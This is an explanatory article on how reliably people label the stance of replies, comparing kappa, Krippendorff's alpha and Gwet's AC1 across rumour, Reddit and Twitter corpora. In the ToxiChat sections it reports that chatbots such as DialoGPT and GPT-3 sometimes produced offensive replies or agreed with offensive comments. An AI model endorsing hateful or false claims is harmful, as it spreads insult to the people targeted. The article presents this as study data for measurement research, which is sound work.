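# How reliable are human labels for stance and endorsement?

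## What is a relational label, and how is agreement on it measured?

Stance annotation means reading a text and recording the position it expresses towards something else, such as an earlier post, a claim, a person or a policy. The reply "Exactly, they never learn" is a complaint about football if it follows a post about a club that has just sacked its fifth manager in three years, but it endorses an insult if it follows a post that calls an ethnic group stupid. Someone who saw only the reply could not tell which was meant. The idea that agreeing with an insult can itself be offensive comes from *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which introduced ToxiChat, a corpus of annotated Reddit threads.

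Researchers collect such judgements from annotators, people who label texts under written instructions. The labels are used to train and test software that tracks rumours or public opinion, and the same judgement is needed to decide whether a chatbot has gone along with a user's false or hateful claim. These uses assume that another careful person reading the same texts would mostly choose the same labels. Testing that assumption requires a measure of agreement, but the standard measures can give values of 0.27 and 0.86 for the same hundred replies.

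### Labels about one text and labels about two

A relational label describes how a text relates to another text or to a named target, whereas an intrinsic label, such as "toxic" or "positive in tone", is meant to describe a text by itself. To label stance, an annotator judges the text's position towards a target, which can be a post, claim, person or policy. That position is the stance, and it is usually for, against or neither.

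A relational label therefore applies to a pair, in this case a text and a target. *Guiding Computational Stance Detection with Expanded Stance Triangle Framework* (Liu, Yap and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pandemic tweet whose author professes belief in science and wears a mask to protect other people. The tweet's stance is "favor" towards mask-wearing and also towards Anthony Fauci, then a leading US public-health official, whom the tweet never mentions. Its stance is "against" towards the claim that covid is a hoax, and "none" towards the deliberately irrelevant target "CD Disk".

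Tone is a poor guide to stance. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* that "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race" is negative in tone but favourable to Hillary Clinton. They also describe a message from someone happy that Donald Trump won as favourable to Clinton. This looks like a mistake, since pleasure at a rival's victory would ordinarily count against her. Such mistakes are easy to make when the stance toward one person has to be inferred from a remark about another.

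The linguist John Du Bois gave one of the most influential accounts of stance in "The stance triangle", a chapter in the collection *Stancetaking in Discourse* (2007). Older definitions involved only a speaker and a proposition. For example, Biber and Finegan, cited in the survey *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), treated stance as the expression of a speaker's attitude or judgement towards a proposition. Du Bois added another speaker. The corners of his triangle are the person taking the stance, the object, and whoever else has taken a stance on that object. In a single act, the speaker evaluates the object, takes up a position by doing so, and aligns to some degree with the other person. In the reply about people who never learn, "they never learn" evaluates a group and places the writer as someone who looks down on it, while "Exactly" aligns the writer with the previous poster.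 An annotator who reads only the reply misses the alignment and can't identify the object, because it is unclear who "they" are.

The triangle also shows that an annotation scheme has to specify whether the target is the earlier post's claim or its author. For example, "You're right, and you're still an idiot" supports the claim but attacks the author, so it should be labeled "agree" only if the target is the claim.

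Researchers use the word "stance" more loosely than these definitions suggest. Bhattacharya and colleagues counted 28 distinct usages in 19 studies. They propose separating stance, which is generally a public statement of an evaluation, from attitude, which is a private evaluation. This distinction is useful here because a stance label records what a reply expresses to its readers, so an annotator can apply it to a chatbot's answer without deciding whether the chatbot believes anything.

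Endorsement is a type of supporting stance in which the speaker accepts the target claim or action as right. A journalist who writes that the minister called the protesters criminals is reporting a claim, and a friend who writes "I can see why you'd feel that way" is acknowledging a feeling. Neither is endorsing anything, though a hurried annotator might mark the friend's reply as agreement.

Texts that take no side go into the no-stance class, which different schemes call "neutral", "comment", "neither" or "ignore". These names are not quite synonyms. A reply may be off the subject, or it may address the subject without taking a side. Some datasets keep "none" and "neutral" separate, but Liu and colleagues merged them to compare corpora. *Stance Detection on Social Media* reports a sociolinguistic argument that no stance is completely neutral, since people tend to place themselves for or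 against whatever they write about. An annotator who accepts this argument will rarely use the no-stance class.

*When Annotators Agree but Labels Disagree* (Zhang, 2026) traces the usual three-way scheme to work on congressional speeches and online debates. The problem hardly arose there because participants explicitly take sides. SemEval-2016, a shared competition for language-processing systems, then applied the scheme to tweets.

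Annotators can disagree about the target of a stance before they judge the stance itself. In *Annotating Multiparty Discourse*, Wacholder, Muresan and colleagues (2014) had five trained graduate students mark every passage in a set of blog comments that responded to an earlier passage, along with the earlier passage. One commenter, for example, planned to leave the iPhone for an Android phone because of the AT&T contract. Another wrote "I am going to switch too", which responds only to the plan. A third replied that the contract was no reason to leave, which responds to both the plan and the reason. The researchers treated each student's passages in turn as the reference and scored the others against them with F1, a measure that penalises both missed and extra passages. When passage boundaries had to match almost exactly, the average scores ranged from 48 to 56 out of 100 for the responses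 and from 26 to 36 for their targets. Stance corpora usually avoid this difficulty by fixing the target in advance. The coefficients below are for fixed targets, so they measure disagreement only about the position taken.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which annotators agree, while validity is whether their labels capture what the researchers set out to measure. If a guideline told annotators to mark "agree" whenever a reply opens with "yes", "right" or "exactly", they would agree with each other almost perfectly, but they would also mark the sarcastic reply "Right, because that worked so well last time" as "agree". James (2026) notes more generally in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, that oversimplified or biased guidelines can yield high agreement.

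Meyer, Mieskes and colleagues (2014), in *DKPro Agreement*, call reliability a necessary precondition for valid conclusions. This is sound where each text has one correct label that annotators are trying to find. It is less clearly sound where a reply supports two defensible readings, and James warns that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. Annotators labeling stance can rarely ask the person who wrote the reply what they meant, so there is seldom an outside check on their labels. Researchers then tend to treat agreement as evidence of validity, although it cannot establish that the labels are valid.

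### Four measures and their ideas of chance

Raw agreement is the share of judgements that match. For two annotators who label the same N texts,

Aₒ = (texts on which the two labels match) / N.

AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from the handbook of the statistician Kilem Gwet, sets out the standard objection. Two people who are unsure and guess will still match some of the time, and with only two options they will match often. Chance-corrected coefficients try to remove this luck. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 share one form,

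coefficient = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ),

in which Aₑ is the agreement that chance would have produced. The coefficient is 1 when the annotators always match and 0 when they match exactly as often as chance predicts. The two statisticians part company over Aₑ.

Jacob Cohen, in 1960, imagined two annotators who label independently of each other while each keeps to their own habits. If the first uses label k for a share pₖ of the texts and the second for a share qₖ, they coincide on that label by luck with probability pₖqₖ, so for kappa

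Aₑ = Σ pₖqₖ.

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Here Dₒ is the observed share of mismatched pairs, and Dₑ is the probability that two labels differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all the annotators' labels. If there are M labels in total and a share πₖ of them are label k, then Dₑ = [M/(M − 1)] × (1 − Σ πₖ²). Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which explains much of its popularity.

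Alpha and kappa are only approximately equivalent for two annotators with complete data, although James describes them as mathematically equivalent. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own label rates, while alpha pools those rates. AgreeStat's algebra shows that alpha is nearly identical to an older coefficient, Scott's pi, with a small-sample correction. The difference between pooled and separate rates matters when annotators use a label at different rates. In AgreeStat's example, one rater puts 55 of 100 cases into a category and the other puts 40 there, and kappa is 0.510 while pi is 0.499. Kappa is slightly higher because the different rates lower its estimate of chance agreement.

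Gwet's picture of chance is quite different. Annotators know the answer for some texts and toss a fair coin for the others. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reconstruct the derivation for two labels. When at least one annotator is tossing a coin, the two match half the time, so chance agreement equals half the share of texts on which anyone tosses. Nobody can observe that share. Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the pooled share of one of the labels. The approximation equals 1 when the labels split evenly, which Gwet takes as a possible hint of guesswork, and shrinks towards 0 as one label takes over. Half of it is 2π(1 − π). For K labels the formula becomes

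Aₑ = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ).

### A worked example

Suppose two annotators label 100 replies as "agree" or "neutral". Both choose "neutral" for 85 replies and "agree" for 3. They disagree on the other 12, with each annotator labeling 6 of them "agree". Each annotator therefore uses "agree" 9 times and "neutral" 91 times.

Raw agreement is 0.88. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.91² + 0.09² = 0.836, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or about 0.27. Gwet's chance agreement is 2 × 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.164, which gives an AC1 of about 0.86. The table compares these results with those for a balanced set of replies that also has 12 disagreements. The last column gives the expected result for two annotators who label 9% of replies "agree" without reading any.

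| | Mostly neutral | Balanced | Mostly neutral, unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 85 | 44 | 82.8 |
| Both agree | 3 | 44 | 0.8 |
| Split | 6 + 6 | 6 + 6 | 8.2 + 8.2 |
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Chance agreement (Cohen) | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Alpha | 0.27 | 0.76 | about 0 |
| Chance agreement (Gwet) | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| AC1 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

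The gap comes from the base rate, meaning how common each label is in the material. In the mostly neutral set, annotators who labeled at random in the same proportions would disagree on about 16.4 replies. The real annotators disagreed on 12, which is 4.4 fewer, a reduction of 27%. That percentage is kappa. In the balanced set, random labeling would produce 50 disagreements, and the real annotators had 38 fewer, a reduction of 76%. When one label is rare, there is little room to disagree. These two annotators would still have matched on 82 of the mostly neutral replies if they had never both chosen "agree" for the same reply. Alpha changes with the base rate for the same reason.

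For a fixed raw agreement, AC1 rises as the labels become lopsided, while kappa drops. AC1 rises because its term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), shrinks. Vach and Gerke point out that this term is also the rate at which two independent annotators with the same labelling habits would *disagree*. The choice of coefficient matters little when the labels are roughly balanced. In AgreeStat's example of 100 cases, where raw agreement is 0.75, kappa, Scott's pi and AC1 all lie between 0.49 and 0.52.

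When almost all items get the same label, kappa can fall far below AC1. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomised individuals or communities. Almost all randomised individuals, and kappa was 0.04 while AC1 was 0.88. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary on AI harms, kappa fell to 0.000 on some subsets while raw agreement and AC1 stayed high. This happened where one annotator had chosen the dominant label every time. If one annotator always chooses "neutral", observed agreement and Cohen's chance agreement both equal the share of texts that the other annotator labels neutral, so kappa is zero.

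### Why neither coefficient is simply right

Zec and colleagues conclude that researchers may always do well to use AC1, and Zhang prefers it for stance because skewed labels lower kappa and alpha even when annotators mostly agree. A reasonable argument for AC1 is that Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement as if annotators labelled *every* text without regard to its content. Real annotators plainly recognise many neutral replies as neutral, so it seems harsh to attribute 84 matches in 100 to chance. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, reports Gwet's view that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5.

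The last column of the table is a problem for that view, because two annotators who read nothing get an AC1 of 0.80. Vach and Gerke give a more extreme example, in which each rater labels 90% of cases positive and the two never agree on a negative. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest possible at those rates, yet AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. For this reason, Vach and Gerke object to interpreting AC1 with the verbal scale that Landis and Koch devised for kappa in 1977. On that scale, the mostly neutral replies would show "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

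Each side has a fair objection to the other's model of chance agreement. The data can't show which model is right, because a table of counts doesn't record which labels were judgements and which were guesses, as AgreeStat itself acknowledges. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, treat chance agreement as the product of a model the researcher chooses. They advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting it with raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient.

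They also ask whether agreement that something is absent is worth anything, which depends on the task. Engineers who leave most boxes on an aircraft inspection list unticked have done useful work if they considered every box. People who disagree about whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck gain nothing by agreeing that it doesn't show a horse. For stance, it depends on how the labels will be used. Someone who wants to know how often a second annotator would have changed a label can use the raw figure, which is 12 times in 100. Someone who wants to find endorsements of insults or false claims needs to look at agreement on the rare label. In the mostly neutral set, at least one annotator marked 15 replies as "agree", but both marked only 3 of them that way. In the balanced set, at least one marked 56 as "agree", and both marked 44 of them that way. Kappa comes closer than AC1 to reflecting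 this difference, so it is the more useful warning when endorsements are rare.

That warning is fragile, though, because kappa can depend on a few rare labels, and such a kappa means little without its confidence interval. If both annotators had chosen "agree" on two of the replies they labeled differently, one where only the first had chosen it and one where only the second had, kappa would have risen from 0.27 to 0.44. In the study by Zec and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.04 ran from −1 to 1, the whole range of the scale.

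### Pairs and majorities

Raw agreement can be calculated in several ways when three or more people label each text. Pairwise agreement is the share of annotator pairs that match. If n people label a text and nₖ of them choose label k, it equals Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [n(n − 1)] for that text. Other studies report how often annotators match the majority label, which gives a higher figure whenever annotators disagree. If three people split two to one, pairwise agreement is 33% and agreement with the majority is 67%. If five people split three to two, the figures are 40% and 60%. Part of the gap arises because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority they are compared with.

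The clinical trials show how much the versions can differ. Zec and colleagues report an observed agreement of 0.842 and an AC1 of 0.881, which is odd because a chance correction can never raise the agreement it starts from. The numbers are consistent if 0.842 is the share of trials (48 of 57) on which all three evaluators agreed. With two categories, the evaluators must then have split two to one on the other nine trials, which makes pairwise agreement 0.895 and agreement with the majority 0.947. The same judgements can therefore be reported as 84%, 89% or 95% agreement before any correction for chance.

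## How well do people agree on whether a reply supports, denies or ignores a post?

The usual labels for replies come from a 2013 study by Procter, Vis and Voss of rumours on Twitter during the 2011 riots in England. They labelled each reply as supporting the rumour, denying it, asking for more evidence, or commenting without helping to settle whether it was true.

In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) measured how consistently people apply these labels. Journalists on the team followed nine news stories, including the Sydney café siege, the Charlie Hebdo shooting and a hoax that the footballer Michael Essien had Ebola. They picked out the tweets that introduced rumours, and a program collected the replies. This produced 2,695 threads. The budget didn't cover labelling them all, so the researchers drew 330 at random,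 containing 4,842 tweets. On a crowdsourcing site, 233 annotators made 68,247 judgements about these tweets, and a majority vote decided each label.

Individual judgements of stance matched the majority label 81.1% of the time for source tweets, which start a thread, and 62.2% of the time for replies. Zubiaga and colleagues attribute the gap to source tweets being less ambiguous and less dependent on context. That is probably part of the explanation, but the question about source tweets was also easier. It had three options (supporting, denying or unclear), while the question about replies had four, and most people who post a rumour are asserting it. The annotators also rated how certain each author sounded, using the same three options for both kinds of tweet. The gap on that question was only 9 points (68.8% against 59.8%), compared with 19 for stance.

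Pairs of annotators would agree less often. If five people labelled each reply, a 62.2% match with the majority would mean that two annotators picked at random agreed on between 33% and 50% of replies, depending on how the votes split.

The 62.2% agreement looks weaker still because most of the tweets are labelled "comment". Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 8*, turned the English threads into training data for RumourEval, a competition for software that classifies replies and predicts whether rumours are true. Of the 4,519 training tweets, 910 support the rumour, 344 deny it, 358 query it and 2,907 (64%) are comments. An annotator who marked every reply "comment" without reading it would have matched the majority label about as often as the real annotators did, and possibly more often. This doesn't show that the real annotators were guessing, because anyone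 who looks for support and denial gives up some easy matches on "comment". But 62.2% is poor evidence that people can recognise support.

A second RumourEval in 2019 kept the four labels and added threads from Reddit, as Gorrell, Bontcheva and colleagues (2018) had proposed in *RumourEval 2019*. *Measuring What Counts* (2020) points out that support and denial help establish whether a rumour is true, while "comment", the most common label, helps least.

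### Why nested replies need two labels

Some replies answer another reply rather than the source post. In *TikStance* (2026), a collection of comments on political TikTok videos, these nested replies make up 23% of 13,876 comments. Zubiaga and colleagues labelled the stance of each nested reply twice, once towards the rumour in the source tweet and once towards the tweet it directly answers.

Zubiaga and colleagues infer a reply's stance on a rumour from its stance on the source tweet. A reply that disagrees with the source tweet denies the rumour if the tweet asserts it, and supports the rumour if the tweet denies it. They warn that this rule may not extend down the thread, because stance is not necessarily transitive. Someone who disagrees with a critic of the source tweet may not agree with the tweet itself.

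A reply that disagrees with a denial of a post doesn't necessarily support the post, because a dispute can have more than two sides. Suppose one tweet reports two gunmen in a café, a second says there are three, and a third says "No, just one." The third tweet contradicts both of the others. A reply can also change what the dispute is about. If the third user only tells the second to stop spreading panic, the reply leaves the number of gunmen open.

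A reply can also agree with a denial without being labelled a denial itself. In one thread that Derczynski and colleagues print, the first post claims that soldiers are back on guard at Canada's Tomb of the Unknown Soldier after a shooting. A second user doesn't believe it. A third tells the second that they "wondered as well" and have asked someone who would know. The third user shares the doubt, but their reply is labelled "comment" towards the rumour, not "deny".

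*TruthStance* (2026), a dataset of conversations from the platform Truth Social, labels each comment's stance only towards the post or comment it directly replies to. The paper infers a comment's stance towards the original post by working back up the thread, and acknowledges that a neutral reply anywhere on the path breaks the inference. A doubtful "neutral" label therefore matters more near the top of a long thread, where it blocks the inference for every comment below it.

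### The French corpus and its "ignore" label

In *French Tweet Corpus for Automatic Stance Detection*, Evrard, Uro and colleagues (2020) measured agreement on both kinds of label, using tweets from the summer of 2018. Eight annotators, all regular Twitter users, read each thread in order. They labelled each reply's stance towards the previous tweet and, if that wasn't the first tweet in the thread, towards the first tweet as well. The annotators saw only two levels of replies, because topics tend to drift further down. The researchers added a fifth label, "ignore", because the original four don't clearly cover replies that are unrelated to the tweet they answer or that the annotator can't understand.

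The team reports Randolph's kappa, which has the same form as Cohen's but treats chance as a blind pick among the available labels. With K labels, chance agreement is 1/K whatever the annotators' habits, which makes it easy to recover the raw agreement:

Aₒ = κ + (1 − κ)/K.

The table gives the results for the three annotators who had the most tweets in common, first with all five labels and then with "ignore" and "comment" merged.

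| Stance towards | Kappa, five labels | Raw agreement | Kappa, four labels | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous tweet (1,757 pairs) | 0.34 | 47% | 0.42 | 57% |
| First tweet (639 pairs) | 0.26 | 41% | 0.45 | 59% |

Merging "ignore" and "comment" into one label raises raw agreement by the share of comparisons in which one annotator chose "ignore" and the other "comment". That share is about 9% for stance towards the previous tweet, roughly a sixth of all disagreements, and about 18% for stance towards the first tweet, or three disagreements in ten. The gains are nearly the same for two other groups of annotators. The two labels are presumably harder to tell apart for the first tweet because a reply to a reply has often drifted partly off the original subject.

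Even with four labels, two annotators disagreed more than 40% of the time. Evrard and colleagues call this agreement moderate but urge caution because the labels are so unbalanced. Randolph's formula, like AC1, is lenient when labels are unbalanced. "Ignore" and "comment" together make up 63% of the annotations in the corpus. If these three annotators used the labels in that proportion, chance agreement by Krippendorff's method would be at least 44%, and alpha would be no higher than about 0.23.

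### Which labels people swap

Two annotators labelled the stance of the same 1,757 replies towards the previous tweet. Each row below covers the replies that the first annotator gave one label, and shows the percentage of them that received each label from the second.

| First annotator | Ignore | Support | Deny | Query | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 59 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 29 |
| Support | 18 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
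| Deny | 17 | 6 | 71 | 1 | 5 |
| Query | 22 | 30 | 22 | 19 | 8 |
| Comment | 17 | 35 | 24 | 2 | 22 |

The two annotators rarely chose opposite sides. When the first chose "support", the second chose "deny" 5% of the time and "ignore" or "comment" 28% of the time. When the first chose "deny", the second chose "support" 6% of the time and "ignore" or "comment" 22% of the time. When both took a side, they chose the same one more than nine times in ten.

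The bottom row of the matrix is the most troubling. When the first annotator labelled a reply "comment", the second agreed only 22% of the time, and chose support 35% of the time and denial 24% of the time. Evrard and colleagues see the matrix as another reason to merge "ignore" with "comment", since the first annotator favoured one and the second the other. Merging removes that confusion, but the second annotator still labelled 59% of the first's comments as support or denial, which is the disagreement that matters for counting supporters and opponents.

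The researchers' description of the labels suggests that annotators disagree because the categories overlap. A reply can support a tweet and also add information to it, so the annotator has to decide whether the reply mostly agrees or mostly adds information.

"Query" had the lowest agreement, at 19%, and the second annotator usually read the first's queries as taking a side. Questions on Twitter are often hostile. Derczynski and colleagues print a thread on the Sydney siege in which one user asks, in ruder words, whether the author has "actually confirmed" that a flag belongs to ISIS or is just talking rubbish. The published label is "query", though many readers would take it as a denial. Queries are rare in the French corpus, so the figures for them may be unstable. In the equivalent matrix for the first tweet, every share in the query row is a multiple of one eighth, allowing for rounding,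 so the row may rest on as few as eight replies.

Both matrices describe a single pair of people with different habits, and another pair would fill the cells differently. Outright reversals are rare in both matrices and in both directions, which makes their rarity a safer finding than the values in individual cells.

### Higher figures from later corpora

Villa-Cox, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Stance in Replies and Quotes (SRQ)*, report a far better result for 5,220 replies and quote tweets. A second annotator gave the same label as the first in 86.83% of cases, and the two disagreed while both were confident in 8.15%. But this check covered only a sample of the tweets that the first annotator had labelled with confidence. The figures exclude doubtful tweets, which went straight to further annotators. The tweets were probably also easier to label, because the team had searched for responses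 containing words such as "hoax", "liar" and "debunked" to collect more denials.

In *DEBAGREEMENT* (Pougué-Biyong, Semenova and colleagues, 2021), three to five trained annotators labelled each pair of a comment and its reply as "agree", "neutral", "disagree" or "unsure". The pairs came from five Reddit forums about politics and social movements. The annotators were unanimous on only 33% of pairs. If every pair had three annotators and every non-unanimous pair split two to one, pairwise agreement would be about 55%, close to the French result. The researchers then dropped 6,246 of their 49,140 pairs because the final label was "unsure" or because fewer than two-thirds of the annotators agreed.

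They describe the boundary between a neutral reply and a positive or negative one as blurred. In one of their examples, a commenter argues that the British government has nothing against immigrants personally but panders to xenophobic voters. The replier accepts that the government knows the country needs immigrants, but doubts that its personal views are so benign. The annotators settled on "neutral". Here the label means partial agreement and partial disagreement rather than no opinion.

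Agreement figures are higher again in corpora of longer conversations. *A Challenge Dataset and Effective Models for Conversational Stance Detection* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) labels the stance of Reddit comments towards named targets such as Tesla and Joe Biden. *Multimodal Multi-turn Conversation Stance Detection* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) does the same for threads that begin with an image. *C-MTCSD* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2025) use data from the Chinese platform Weibo. Three annotators labelled each of the 39,600 items in *A Context-Aware Dataset for Stance Detection in Bioethical Controversies on Reddit* (2026).

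| Corpus | Published agreement | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues, MT-CSD, 2024 | Kappa 0.83 | "Favor" and "against" only |
| Niu and colleagues, MmMtCSD, 2024 | Kappa 0.68 to 0.81 | "Favor" and "against" only |
| Niu and colleagues, C-MTCSD, 2025 | Kappa 0.93 | "Favor" and "against" only, with a second round for disputed items |
| Ding and colleagues, ZS-CSD, 2025 | Cohen's kappa 0.83 | "Favor", "against" and "neutral" |
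| *A Context-Aware Dataset for Stance Detection in Bioethical Controversies on Reddit* | Raw agreement 91% | Average over six bioethical topics |

The first three rows leave out the no-stance class, although "none" is the label for 49% of the items in MT-CSD. The omission is visible in MT-CSD's average kappa of 0.83, which is higher than its average raw agreement of 0.76. That would be impossible if both covered the same items. *MT2-CSD* (Niu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reprints the figures for the five named targets with the two headings swapped, so the average kappa may be 0.76. With either set of headings, kappa is higher than raw agreement for at least two of the targets.

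Measured agreement can be much higher when "none" is left out. When both French annotators thought a reply took a side, they agreed on whether it supported or denied the post about 93% of the time. If support and denial were equally common among those replies, kappa would be about 0.85. With all five labels, Randolph's kappa was only 0.34 for the three annotators with 1,757 replies in common.

Ding and colleagues did include the no-stance class, so their 0.83 is more impressive. But three experts first read each conversation and chose targets on which people could express a clear stance, and the "neutral" label also covered irrelevant comments, so nobody had to separate the two. For C-MTCSD, the researchers sent 7,009 items with low agreement or serious errors back for relabelling and kept only the data that passed. Agreement can therefore be high when researchers choose the targets and remove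 the hard cases, but someone who has to label whatever replies arrive can't do either.

Most of these figures also concern a named topic, not the post being replied to. When Niu and colleagues asked about the post itself in MmMtCSD, kappa was 0.68, compared with 0.72 for Bitcoin and 0.81 for Tesla. In MT2-CSD, the post again had the lowest score on the measure reported as kappa, at 0.65, compared with 0.71 to 0.79 for the named targets. The comparison is loose because the posts cover many subjects, but both corpora suggest that people find it harder to judge a comment's stance towards a post than towards Tesla.

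### Does the reply take a side at all?

Annotators have the most trouble deciding whether a reply takes a side at all. A small test in *Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests the same, although it used free-standing statements rather than replies. Four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral towards or supporting an item on an agenda. Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient for several annotators that treats all disagreements alike, was 0.40. A version of alpha that penalises a disagreement between "oppose" and "support" more than one involving "neutral" was 0.56. The higher alpha means that disagreements between "oppose" and "support" were rarer, relative to those involving "neutral", than they would be under random labelling. Both estimates are rough because there were only 40 statements, and the 95% interval for the alpha runs from 0.37 to 0.71.

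Support may be harder than denial to distinguish from comment. The annotators of SRQ marked whether each stance was explicit or implied, and judged 76% of the supporting responses implicit, compared with 23% of the denials. The search terms must account for some of this difference, since they favoured blunt denials. But people can also agree by simply carrying on the conversation, whereas they usually have to state disagreement. Derczynski and colleagues remark that comments often express implicit support, because the absence of dispute is a soft signal of agreement. An annotator who accepts this will label as support many replies that a stricter annotator labels as comments.

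More labels can make part of the no-stance class clearer. *MMDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge stance on social media, divides the class into "elaborates", "query", "neutral" and "unrelated", and adds a label for replies that are unclear or have several equally reasonable readings. It also counts a rhetorical question that signals opposition as disagreement, so the rude question about the flag would probably be labelled as disagreement. But annotators could still label a reply that adds a helpful fact without saying "I agree" as either "agree" or "elaborates", depending on how clear they think support has to be.

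## Are stance labels less reliable than toxicity labels?

A fair comparison of stance and toxicity labels needs both kinds of label on the same texts, because texts, annotators and instructions differ between corpora. Only a few studies have collected both this way, and which kind is more reliable varies between them. In ToxiChat, stance labels were much less reliable than offensiveness labels after correction for chance, but in an older corpus of forum debates, stance labels were clearly more reliable.

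### ToxiChat: higher raw agreement, lower alpha

Baheti and colleagues built ToxiChat to find out whether chatbots go along with offensive remarks. They took 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019, half chosen at random and half because a classifier predicted that the last comment was offensive. Two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, then added replies. Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, annotated each thread. They marked every comment as offensive or safe, where "offensive" meant toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, intentionally or not. They also marked each comment's stance towards every earlier comment in the thread as "agree", "disagree" or "neutral".

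Pairs of workers gave the same label slightly more often for stance (85.1%) than for offensiveness (82.8%). Yet Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22 for stance and 0.42 for offensiveness. The chance agreement behind each alpha follows from the published figures. Since α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, the expected disagreement is Dₑ = Dₒ/(1 − α):

- Stance: 0.149/0.78 = 0.191, so chance agreement is about 81%.
- Offensiveness: 0.172/0.58 = 0.297, so chance agreement is about 70%.

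Chance agreement is so high for stance because about 89% of the labels in the corpus are neutral, with roughly ten neutral labels for every "agree" and forty for every "disagree". The design contributed to this by having workers judge each comment against every earlier one, including unrelated ones. Offensive comments were more common than "agree" and "disagree" labels, partly because the researchers had searched for them. A chance agreement of 70% on a two-way label implies that workers chose "offensive" about 18% of the time.

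If the two labels swapped chance agreements and kept their raw agreement, alpha would be 0.50 for stance and 0.10 for offensiveness, so the rarity of "agree" and "disagree" would explain more than the whole gap. But raw agreement would not stay the same, because if more replies took a side, workers would see more replies that are hard to judge and would probably disagree more often.

A better test assumes workers who are equally good at both tasks. Suppose each comment either is or isn't offensive, and each worker independently catches some share of the offensive comments (hits) and wrongly flags some share of the others (false alarms). Each row below reproduces ToxiChat's published figures for offensiveness. The last column gives the alpha the same workers would reach on a label they used for about 10% of their judgements, roughly how often ToxiChat's workers chose "agree" or "disagree".

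| False alarms | Hits | Alpha for offensiveness | Alpha for the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 8% | 80% | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Rarity could therefore explain none of the gap between 0.42 and 0.22, half of it, or slightly more than all of it, depending on how often workers label inoffensive comments as offensive. The published figures fit all three rows. The model is crude, since it merges "agree" with "disagree" and assumes that every comment has a right answer. But it shows that ToxiChat's two alphas aren't enough to establish that stance is harder to judge than offence.

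One worker's "agree" label was weak evidence. When a worker marked a comment as agreeing or disagreeing with an earlier one, a second worker chose the same side only about 30% of the time, a figure that depends on an estimate of how often workers took sides. When a worker marked a comment as offensive, a second worker did so just over half the time. The size of this difference matters more than its cause to someone who has to act on single labels.

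Agreement was also rare only on average across the corpus. On Reddit, 42% of replies to offensive comments agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. Agreement was thus fairly common in the replies that Baheti and colleagues most wanted to study, and alpha for those replies alone could be quite different.

### Lower agreement on chatbot replies

Workers agreed less about the chatbots' replies than about those written by people. For stance, alpha was 0.18 on chatbot replies and 0.26 on human ones. For offensiveness, it was 0.32 and 0.45. Alpha was about 30% lower on chatbot replies for both labels, so the drop wasn't specific to stance.

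Baheti and colleagues think incoherence is the likely cause. Workers judged about 25% of DialoGPT's replies and 12.5% of GPT-3's to be implausible in context, and it is hard to tell whether an incoherent reply agrees with anything. Incoherence shouldn't be a problem for systems that write more fluently than these 2020 models. But the rarity of offensive replies may still be a problem, because alpha tends to be lower for rarer labels however well the chatbot writes. Both chatbots were offensive less often than people were (179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies and 389 of GPT-3's).

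### The Internet Argument Corpus: stance comes out ahead

The Internet Argument Corpus, a collection of posts from the debate site 4forums.com, gives the opposite result. *A Corpus for Research on Deliberation and Debate* (Walker, Tree and colleagues, 2012) puts its full size at 390,704 posts. The agreement figures come from a survey in *How can you say such things?!?* (Abbott, Walker and colleagues, 2011), which showed Mechanical Turk workers 10,003 pairs of texts, each a quotation from an earlier post and the response to it. Five to seven workers answered the same questions about each pair. They received no definitions, so they used their own understanding of words such as "sarcasm".

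| Question about the response | Answer format | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Does it agree or disagree with the earlier post? | Scale | 0.62 |
| Is it nice or nasty? | Scale | 0.46 |
| Is it respectful, or does it attack or insult? | Scale | 0.42 |
| Does it argue from fact or appeal to emotion? | Scale | 0.32 |
| Is it sarcastic? | Yes or no | 0.22 |

Stance labels were more reliable than the labels for both of the questions closest to toxicity. Workers' answers to those two questions were strongly correlated (r = 0.84), so the two comparisons provide little more evidence than one would.

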